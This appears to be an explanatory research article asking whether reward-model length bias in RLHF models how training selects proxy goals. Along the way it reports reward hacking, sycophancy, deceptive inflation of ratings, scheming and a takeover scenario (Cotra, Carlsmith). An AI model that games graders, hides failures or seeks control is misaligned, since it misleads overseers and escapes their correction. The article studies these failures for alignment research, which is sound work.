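# Can reward-model length bias serve as a model of proxy-goal selection in alignment training?

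## What are reward models, length bias and proxy goals?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers during training. Developers fit it to human judgements about which of two answers is better and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The score is an imperfect proxy for quality. One well-documented flaw is length bias, in which two answers of equal quality get different scores because one is longer.

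Suppose a user asks how long it takes to drive 150 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour. One answer is "Two and a half hours, since 150 divided by 60 is 2.5." Another restates the question, explains that travel time depends on distance and speed, does the division, repeats the result under a bold heading and ends by wishing the user a pleasant trip. Both are correct, but a reward model with a length bias might give the short answer a score of 1.0 and the padded one 2.0 (invented figures).

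On its own, length bias is an engineering nuisance. It interests AI safety researchers because it resembles a failure they fear in far more capable systems, where training meant to instill one quality ends up selecting another that was only correlated with it. How useful the comparison is depends on exactly what the training selects, and in which network.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual form. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task, such as dialogues or summaries. The result is the reference model, $\pi_{ref}$. For each prompt $x$, they sample two answers from this model, and a human rater picks the better one.

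To turn these choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r_1$ for the reward $r(x,y_1)$ of the first answer and $r_2$ for that of the second. The probability of a choice is then:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives the padded answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores would give it 50%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 2.0 means nothing in isolation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an added constant that can differ between prompts.

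The reward model itself is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ the one the rater turned down, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the rater chose the padded answer, the invented scores incur a loss of 0.31. If the rater chose the short one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

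This loss has no term for correctness or helpfulness, so any feature that helps predict the raters' choices will lower it. A cue here is any feature of an answer or situation that a network can use to predict what earns reward. Length is a cue whenever raters choose the longer answer more often than not. Their reasons for doing so don't affect the loss. The reward that the Bradley-Terry model assumes is also just whatever governs the raters' choices, so if they like long answers for their own sake, even a reward model that fits them perfectly will score long answers higher.

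In the last stage the language model trains against these scores. The model in this role is the policy, the standard term for whatever produces the answers or actions and trains to score well. Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the average score of the policy's answers. The second subtracts a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

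The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The policy $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective because, for a given prompt, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write the short answer and the padded one. With $\beta$ at 1, the one-point gap makes the padded answer 2.7 times as likely as the short one. At 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and at 0.1 it is about 22,000. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023),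 a study of length in RLHF, uses 0.04 in its standard runs, where a one-point gap would imply odds of tens of billions to one. A real run has limited steps and may not get close to this optimum, but the pressure is still toward the padded answer.

The scale of the reward matters as much as $\beta$. Multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still lead to different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note. A length bonus can thus change a policy without flipping any ranking, just by widening the gap between the rewards of two answers.

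Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, the policy trains directly on the raters' comparisons. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Any cue in the comparisons therefore affects the policy directly. Lamparth and colleagues cite verbose policies as a recurring result of training with or without a separate reward model.

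### When a preference for length is a bias

A reward model has a length bias when an answer's length changes its score even though its quality stays the same. The bias can favor long answers or short ones.

The easiest evidence of length bias to collect is a correlation between length and score. Singhal and colleagues found a strong one in their reward models, but they acknowledge that length may be legitimate to optimize, since a longer answer may be more informative. A pupil learning about speed could well prefer the longer answer to the driving question if the good wishes were removed. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that explain more, its scores will correlate with length even if length itself has no effect on them.

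Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, state the problem in causal terms. The naive estimate takes the average score of long answers and subtracts the average score of short ones. What one wants is the average change in score from altering one attribute of an answer and nothing else:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. Ordinary data does not contain such pairs, so a language model writes them. The model also fixes typos and smooths the prose. To cancel these unwanted edits, the method rewrites an answer to change the attribute, rewrites the result to change it back, and compares the two rewrites, since both contain the edits.

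Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where the true effect should be zero. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The naive and single-rewrite estimates drifted away from zero as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. On leading reward models of the time, the double-rewrite method gave a much smaller effect of length than the naive comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation.

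That conclusion may not hold for length, because the cancellation works only if the unwanted edits are the same in both directions. A model tends to add content when it lengthens an answer and cut content when it shortens one.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separated length from content more crudely. They studied language models acting as judges, which differ from reward models but show a similar length bias. When they tripled the length of GPT-4's answer by pasting it three times, adding no information, the judge chose it less often than the original. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the judge's preference mainly because longer answers contain more information. But the repetition is also an obvious defect, so the test cannot rule out a smaller preference for length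 itself in well-formed answers.

A narrower test uses correctness, a part of quality that anyone can check. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) generated three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. None of the five reward models tested did. An older one favoured verbosity, and several newer ones penalized it, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. That ranking is a mistake even if 477 words is too long for a school problem. By this definition, the models have a length bias regardless of how much of the raw correlation reflects information.

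Style bias is like length bias, but for presentation. A reward model has it when it scores lists, bold type, a confident tone or favoured words higher than their usefulness to the reader justifies. Fein and colleagues tested tone by putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of otherwise identical answers, and all five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Lambert argues in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that style has value of its own and is hard to separate from content. A numbered list, for example, can make instructions easier to follow.

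### A wrong reward, a cue and a goal

People discussing length bias often conflate a wrong reward, a cue inside a reward model and a goal inside a policy. These faults are in different places, and each can occur without the others.

A wrong reward is a fault in the feedback, which reinforces something the developers do not want. It does not have to come from a learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues deliberately built one from a formula that gives the highest reward to answers of a target length, regardless of their content. When a policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, this is usually called reward hacking. A policy that learns to pad its answers to the driving question is a mild example.

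A cue inside a reward model is part of how that particular network computes its scores. Two reward models might both give the padded answer 2.0, one because of its length and the other because of the bold heading. To tell them apart by their scores, we would need to test them on more answers. Fein and colleagues instead computed the average difference between a network's internal activations on verbose and on concise correct answers. Removing that component reduced the effect of length on the scores. But a reward model only maps text to a number, so it takes no actions and pursues no goal.

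A proxy goal is a goal that a policy, the system that acts, pursues in place of the intended goal because the two were correlated in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective, which the reward expresses, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to optimize in a new environment. They trained one agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. The reward was correct, and no reward model was involved.

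This kind of failure, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there, is called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the policy still be capable of the intended task, so an agent that merely breaks down does not count. They treat a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The policy need not represent the goal internally or desire it.

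Suppose a policy has learned from a biased reward model to pad its answers. Shah and colleagues would class this as a flawed specification, because the padding was rewarded. The padding alone does not show what goal the policy has. It may have a fixed habit of writing at length, or it may pursue high scores by whatever means work. Both are consistent with its behaviour in training, and only a situation in which they lead to different behaviour could distinguish them.

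The reward model's training more closely resembles the maze example. If raters chose responses for their quality, and the better responses happened to be longer, then the labels were correct but the reward model still learned to rely on the wrong feature. In that case, the analogy is between a reward model that relies on a cue and an agent that pursues a goal.

### Learned and checkable rewards in 2026

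Training now also uses sources of reward other than learned reward models. In mathematics and code, a program can often compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on generating research plans, calls training on such checkable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning. But developers may also want to reward qualities that a correctness check doesn't measure, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and answer length among them.

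For open-ended tasks, many researchers use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results into a score. Rubrics also supplement checkable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

A rubric still needs a grader, usually a learned model. The grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is a reward model trained to match the median verdict of several frontier models, and it writes out its assessment of each criterion. *PaperGym* notes that policies can exploit the blind spots of such graders.

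Developers still use RLHF and related methods where no program can check the objective. They also use reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers and to filter training data, according to Fein and colleagues. In a well-known failure in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it three days later because it endorsed almost anything users said. Lambert reports that the update used a reward model built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal overpowered the primary rewards. He also reports reward hacking on tasks that programs can check, where models exploit the graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

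## Why might length bias show training choosing "seem good" over "be good"?

An answer seems good if it scores well with the evaluator, and is good if it has the quality developers want the evaluator to measure. Training acts only on the score, so as long as score and quality agree, a system's behaviour can't show whether it has learned to seem good or to be good. Length bias looks like a case where score and quality diverged and training favoured the score.

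### The argument in premises

The argument from length bias to the goals of AI systems runs as follows:

1. Developers wanted the reward model to learn the quality of answers.
2. Their data contained signs of quality, such as sound reasoning, and also features that merely correlate with quality, such as length.
3. Training gave length more weight than its predictivity warrants.
4. Gradient descent on feedback, which produced the reward model, also trains policies.
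5. So we should expect policies to acquire goals that merely correlate with good scores.

Predictivity is how often a cue agrees with the training label. If raters choose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, length has a predictivity of 60%. How much weight length warrants depends on what else the network can detect. A network that could detect only length would do best to score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. But if raters choose the longer of two equally good answers only half the time, length adds nothing for a network that measures quality perfectly, and any effect of length on its scores is unwarranted.

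Real reward models judge quality imperfectly, so they predict raters' choices better if they also give some weight to length, much as an examiner who can't follow a proof might give some credit for its neatness. This is still a length bias, but it would be odd to say that training chose length over quality when the network used length to make up for what it couldn't judge. The argument works only if the network could have learned to judge quality but relied on length anyway.

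Nobody seriously disputes that developers want quality or that their data contain correlates of it. Whether training overweights length is an empirical question, and answering it requires separating what training adds from what raters prefer. Gradient descent trains both reward models and policies, but that is weak evidence about the goals of agents, because it also trains image classifiers, and nobody infers much about agents' goals from those. To conclude that training chooses "seem good" over "be good", we need to assume that the same tendency appears in networks that act, and that it gives them goals and not just habits. Some researchers reject the second assumption, arguing that reward can shape behaviour without becoming something the policy pursues.

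### Two older worries

The idea that training chooses "seem good" over "be good" is older than the studies of length bias. It combines worries about what people can measure and what networks learn to pursue.

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) raises the measurement worry. As *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarizes it, machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to optimize than hard-to-measure ones, so people end up optimizing the easy ones well past the point where they track what anyone wants. (The critic doubts that this is likely enough to be worth worrying about.) In the discussion below his essay, Christiano imagines AI systems that choose actions by predicting whether people would rate videos of the results as acceptable. He thinks such systems could avoid crude disasters such as killing people, but he worries that the videos would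 still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Carl Shulman replies that this state wouldn't last, since people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, while people who had lost that power would soon lose what power they had left.

Christiano says that the only problem in this part of his scenario is specifying goals, which means the reward is wrong. If raters simply like long answers, length bias is a small example of a wrong reward.

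Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, worry that a network's goals may differ from the reward even when the reward is right. They consider networks that search internally for plans or outputs that score well on an objective of their own. Training selects these networks by their outputs, so it won't reject an internal objective that leads to good outputs in training. A network is proxy-aligned if it optimizes something that correlated with the training objective during training. For example, a cleaning robot might have the objective of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but in a new home it might vacuum up the soil from a potted plant instead.

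They give several reasons why training might favour proxies:

- The training data may fit many objectives equally well, and most of these will be the wrong ones.
- A proxy can save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain simply avoids the table leg.
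- Some proxies are simpler to encode than the intended objective.
- Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the other parts as they are. Pursuing a proxy may need fewer parts to be in place, so a system might become good at pursuing proxies first and better aligned only later, if at all.

These arguments are informal, and Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative. Two of the reasons apply fairly directly to reward models, because length is simple to compute and a set of comparisons may not distinguish it well from quality. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of underdetermined goals partially analogous to the problem in reward learning, where the data may not identify the correct reward. The argument about saving computation applies less well, because it concerns a system that uses the saved computation to make better plans, and a reward model doesn't plan.

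They also distinguish learning a goal from learning to predict a reward. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the light. A policy whose goal is button presses and a policy whose goal is light will both press the button as often as they can, so training can't distinguish them. But the reward arrives only when the lamp comes on, so a network that has to predict the reward at each moment would be less accurate if it predicted the reward at the button press. Training therefore puts more direct pressure on a reward model than on a policy's goal. If a reward model can learn a mere correlate despite that pressure, a policy might acquire one as a goal even more easily. But goals and reward models therefore form under different conditions, which weakens any inference from one to the other.

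### From flawed ratings to the pursuit of scores

Cotra (2022) combines the two worries in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company that trains one very capable model on a wide range of difficult tasks, largely with human feedback. Raters make systematic errors, so in some situations deceit earns more reward than honesty. For example, the model could earn reward by telling people what they want to hear or making them think its work was better than it was. She expects the model to understand its own training well enough to exploit these errors, like an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grades.

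She then argues that such a model would probably try to take control once it could, assuming that companies race ahead, that this kind of training scales far enough, and that companies take only basic precautions. She adopts these assumptions to see what follows, and says she does not necessarily believe the first and last. Her conclusion does not require the model to want reward, since taking control would also serve most other aims.

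Raters' bias toward long answers would be a mild example of the systematic errors in Cotra's argument. But a policy can learn to pad its answers by trial and error without knowing that raters exist. Cotra's scenario depends on a model that knows why an answer scores well and looks for other ways to get the same effect, and length bias is not an example of that.

The conclusion that policies acquire "goals that merely correlate with good scores" also covers several kinds of model. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates models that want reward on the current training episode from models that have picked up some other goal, such as following their curiosity. It also distinguishes schemers, which perform well in training as a way to gain power later. To show why the difference matters, Carlsmith compares buggy software written to impress a naive supervisor with software written to embezzle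 money without the supervisor noticing. A model that wants reward would mostly have reason to produce the first kind, while a schemer might produce both.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* broadens the category of reward-seekers to include models that want, for example, to keep being deployed. It also describes "kludges", collections of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All of these can behave almost identically in training, so which one emerges depends on other factors, such as how simple the motive is. The post treats rote tricks, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, as a separate category. It says models with only such tricks are probably less dangerous, because they are less ambitious and less coherent outside familiar circumstances.

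Padding looks most like a rote trick. If training favours whichever correlate is easiest to learn, we should expect a policy with many such tricks, each tied to a feature that raters or reward models happen to score highly. Pursuing good scores as such is not easy to learn, because it requires some notion of an evaluator and of what will score well. So even if length bias is evidence about policies, it may be evidence against the unified drive to seem good that Cotra and Carlsmith discuss.

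None of the passages discussed here mentions length or style bias. Their support for the thesis comes from evolution, imagined robots and reasoning about incentives. Length bias is possible evidence that came later, and the thesis doesn't depend on it.

### When raters can't see everything

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives "seem good" a precise meaning by modeling a rater who sees only part of what an AI system does and rewards what they believe happened.

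Write $s$ for the full sequence of events, $G(s)$ for its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ for what the rater observes. From the observation the rater forms a belief $B$ about what took place. The rater then compares two observations in the Bradley-Terry manner, using expected value under this belief. Ordinary RLHF ignores the gap between events and observations. With unlimited data, and observations that depend on events without any randomness, it learns this reward, up to a constant:

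$$G_{obs}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

This is how good the events look. The rater overestimates them by $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{obs} - G)$ or underestimates them by $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{obs})$. For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value, $J_{obs}(\pi)$ the average apparent value, and $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ the average errors. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

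- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{obs}$. It looks better, and the rater overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$. The rater underestimates it less, but it does worse at the task.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both with his childhood chores. His example of deceptive inflation is sweeping debris under the couch. His example of overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see it while they are trying to watch television.

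Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF favours is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not one RLHF favours, then the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. By definition,

$$J_{obs}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The favoured policy has a higher $J_{obs}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$. Only the error terms can explain this, so the favoured policy has either more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

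One of their examples involves length. An assistant has to install a software package, and the rater sees only the log. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. The assistant can also turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log the rater would rather not read. Or it can skip the installation, which also leaves no message.

In an invented example, a rater values a successful installation with an empty log at 10, a successful one with a long log at 8, and a skipped one at 0. Installation succeeds 80% of the time, and a failure is worth 0 and always produces a visible error. If the log is empty, the rater believes with probability $p$ that the package is installed, so the expected value to the rater is $10p$.

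| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent value, $p = 0.9$ | Apparent value, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the default log | 8.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Installs with the verbose log | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The default installation is the best choice, but it never gets the highest score. With a trusting rater ($p = 0.9$), RLHF favours skipping the work. The rater overestimates the result by 9 points, which is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the rater can't underestimate work that wasn't done. With a sceptical rater ($p = 0.5$), RLHF favours the verbose installation. The average underestimation falls from 4 points to zero while the true value falls from 8 to 6.4, which is overjustification without deceptive inflation. RLHF's preference switches at $p = 0.64$, where an empty log looks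 as good to the rater as the verbose installation.

Lang and colleagues ran small simulations of this kind with a synthetic rater. They varied the rater's trust and its dislike of long logs, and the learned behaviour switched where their theory predicted in all but four cases. This tests the mathematics but not how real raters behave. The model also assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to expected value, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is false in practice.

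In this example the rater dislikes length but rewards it anyway, because a long log is evidence of work they can't otherwise see. Someone rating an answer on an unfamiliar subject may similarly take detail as a sign of care. The same reasoning can also favour short outputs, since the trusting rater rewards an output that reports nothing.

In this setup, the reward model fits the rater exactly and doesn't overweight any cue, yet a policy trained on it still learns to seem good at the expense of being good. A reward model's preference for length therefore doesn't by itself show that training selected the wrong feature. The preference may come from what raters could see.

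Knowing the rater's beliefs would help only in some cases. In the log example, a developer who knew them exactly could work back from the choices to the true values. In another example, the assistant can suppress error messages while it installs a graphics driver and related software. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the two values. The developer then can't tell from the feedback how bad it is to hide errors.

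These definitions describe only behaviour. Emmons tells Filan that the authors deliberately made no assumption about the agent's internal processes. An agent that found by trial and error that hiding debris earns approval counts as deceptive, even if it has no idea what the rater believes. A policy can therefore meet the formal definition without having "seem good" as a goal.

### Three readings of the comparison

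How much we can learn about AI goals from length bias depends on what kind of comparison we make. One system can serve as a model of another if the same mechanism produces the effect in both, and if findings about one correctly predict what the other does in cases nobody has checked yet. Similar outcomes alone aren't enough. For example, engineers can learn about ships by towing small hulls through tanks because water resists both hulls by the same physics, and measurements on the small hull predict the drag on the large one.

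On the least demanding reading, length bias is an illustration. It gives people a concrete example, which they can measure for themselves, of training that selects a correlate. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution in much the same way. They call it an evocative analogy and to some extent an existence proof, and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. An illustration doesn't need to share a mechanism with what it illustrates, but it must be an instance of it. If reward models favour length only because raters do, length bias illustrates a flawed reward rather than the selection of a wrong cue.

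On a stronger reading, length bias is a model of how training selects cues. Two likely factors are how well a cue predicts the training signal (its predictivity) and how easily a network can extract and use it (its availability). If these decide what reward models learn, and policies learn in the same way, then experiments on reward models should predict what policies rely on. For example, if balancing the lengths in a tenth of the comparisons removed most of a reward model's length bias, we might expect moving the cheese in a tenth of the training mazes to have a large effect on the agent that learned to run to the corner. If such predictions kept failing, this reading would be wrong, even if both networks rely on misleading cues. They might fail because a reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while a policy generates its own experience and can only learn from the behaviour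 it happens to try.

The strongest reading takes length bias as evidence about the goals that policies acquire. This requires length bias to be more likely if policies tend to acquire proxy goals than if they don't. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that policies acquire proxy goals, and expects length bias with 90% probability if they do and 85% if they acquire only habits. Observing length bias would raise the 50% to about 51%. If the 85% were 30% instead, it would rise to 75%. The 51% result seems closer to the truth, because someone who thinks policies learn only habits has no reason to be surprised that a scoring network is sensitive to length.

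Better evidence would come from a test that separates habits from goals. We could credibly tell a policy that has learned to pad its answers that the grader now prefers short ones. A policy that pursues high scores should become brief, while one that pads out of habit should keep padding. To separate the habit from a goal of producing long answers, we could limit each message to fifty words. A policy with only the habit would reach the limit, but one with the goal might spread its answer over ten messages.

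## How strong is the bias, and does it come from raters or from training?

The most detailed early measurements of length bias date from 2023, when Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. They built every reward model on Llama-7B, a small open language model from that year.

- WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons by human raters of answers to general questions.
- Stack holds 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
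- RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of chat replies, and no human compared them. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, and the other counts as preferred.

The bias was measured by sampling eight answers to each prompt and correlating length with score within each prompt. This matters because a correlation across prompts might only reflect that some questions call for longer answers and also tend to get better ones.

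| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that fit the rule "the longer answer wins" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Labels the reward model predicts correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing the data by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Labels predicted correctly after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Share of the policy's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
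| Policy's win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Policy's win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Always picking the longer answer predicts these labels only slightly better than chance. Yet on WebGPT the correlation between length and score is 0.72, so length accounts for about half the variation in the scores.

Policies trained against these reward models wrote longer answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the score rose by 0.82 points overall but only 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same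 bin. When a stronger KL penalty held answers to about 120 tokens, the share not due to length was 15%. This share was higher on Stack, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit.

They then threw the learned reward away and used the formula mentioned earlier, which pays most for answers of a target length. With $L$ as the target, the reward is:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

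On WebGPT, the policy trained on this formula beat its starting model in 56% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the learned reward did so in 58%. On the other two datasets, the formula did slightly better than the learned reward.

The judges in these contests were language models standing in for human raters, and they may favour longer answers, but that can't explain all of the wins. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave answers of 141 tokens that won only 48% of the time, while the length-only policy won 56% of the time with answers of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because adding repetitive filler would have moved the policy further from the starting model than writing more descriptively. When they dropped the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. By this test, a reward learned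 from nearly 20,000 human comparisons did about as well as a word count.

They also tried to fix the problem by changing the policy's training, which meant strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling the reward, subtracting a penalty for length or discarding long answers. These changes often shortened the answers, but never to their original length, and the last two often stopped the reward from rising at all. This suggested that the reward model was the main cause.

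### Copying and amplifying

A reward model could favour long answers because raters like them and it learns that preference, or because training turns a slight bias towards length in raters' choices into a much stronger one. Better raters would solve the problem in the first case but might not in the second.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the size of a copied preference. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers with probability $p$, a reward model that reproduces their choices gives the longer answer an advantage of

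$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and anything beyond that is amplification. The three datasets don't reveal $p$, because their answers differ in quality as well as length. But the labels do set a rough limit. Even a network that could detect nothing but which answer is longer would only be justified in an advantage of 0.23 points on WebGPT, where the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. On Stack the figure is 0.39 and on RLCD 0.54.

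The 55.7% figure and the correlation of 0.72 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that training amplified the preference. The correlation reflects how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how large the bonus for length is. Suppose length typically moves the scores of eight answers up or down by 0.2 points, and everything else the reward model can detect independently moves them by another 0.2. The correlation is then 0.71, although the bonus is small. A reward model can therefore reproduce a weak preference exactly and still show a high correlation, provided it has learned little else. The reward model may well have learned little else on WebGPT, where it correctly predicted only about six more labels in a hundred than the length rule did.

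The policy's gains allow a rough estimate of the length bonus. On WebGPT, 130 extra tokens added about 0.8 points of reward, which would give the longer answer a 69% chance of winning a comparison, well above the 55.7% for pairs in the data. But many of those pairs presumably differ by much less than 130 tokens, and a larger difference in length may deserve a larger bonus.

Better evidence for amplification comes from the reward model's mistakes. Singhal and colleagues passed the data through the reward model five times and recorded, for each training pair, the margin by which it scored the preferred answer above the other. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the two scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, both on pairs the model got right and on pairs it got wrong.

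If the network had only copied the raters' 56% tendency to choose the longer answer, length would not have made it so confident. It had also already seen the correct labels for these pairs several times. The inference would be weaker if raters chose the longer answer far more often when the difference in length was large, since some of the confidence would then be justified. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased examples may dominate the training, which fits networks' general tendency to learn easy cues first. However, the bias doesn't depend on those examples alone. When they retrained on roughly the half of the data with the lowest margins, the correlation with length on WebGPT only dropped from 0.72 to 0.67.

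### What balancing the data can and can't show

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data by removing pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation with length disappeared.

This doesn't distinguish copying from amplifying, since both need some pattern in the labels. It does count against the idea that reward models favour length whatever the labels are. The WebGPT result is weak evidence, because the balanced reward model predicted only 52.6% of labels correctly, and a network that has learned almost nothing won't have learned a length bias either. Stack is better evidence, because its labels did contain something other than length for a network to learn. The balanced reward model still predicted 61.9% of them correctly, and a policy trained against it wrote answers of 148 tokens, down from 203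 before training. Those answers beat the ones from the standard reward model's policy 57% of the time.

On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, which Singhal and colleagues take to mean that the bias is harder to remove there. Human raters' taste can't be the cause, because there were no human raters. But the reward model may have learned to recognize helpful content rather than to favor length, since it still predicted 73% of the balanced labels. The labels record which reply came from a model prompted to be helpful, and when replies average only 45 tokens, a more helpful reply will often be longer.

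Another of their experiments suggests that reward models can fit the labels while relying less on length. They added training pairs in which the worse answer came from a different question. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell by half, to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly. But if the extra pairs taught the network to score answers on whether they fit the question, scores would vary more for that reason, and the correlation with length would fall even if the bonus for length stayed the same.

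### What people prefer when the content is the same

To test directly whether reward models copy raters' length bias or amplify it, researchers have to show people and reward models the same pairs of answers, with the same content at different lengths. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots. GPT-4o lengthened an answer to each question and then shortened the result, following the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

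People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons, scored it higher in 60.1% of pairs on average. If the reward models had matched the preferences of people like these, they would have scored the shorter version higher more often.

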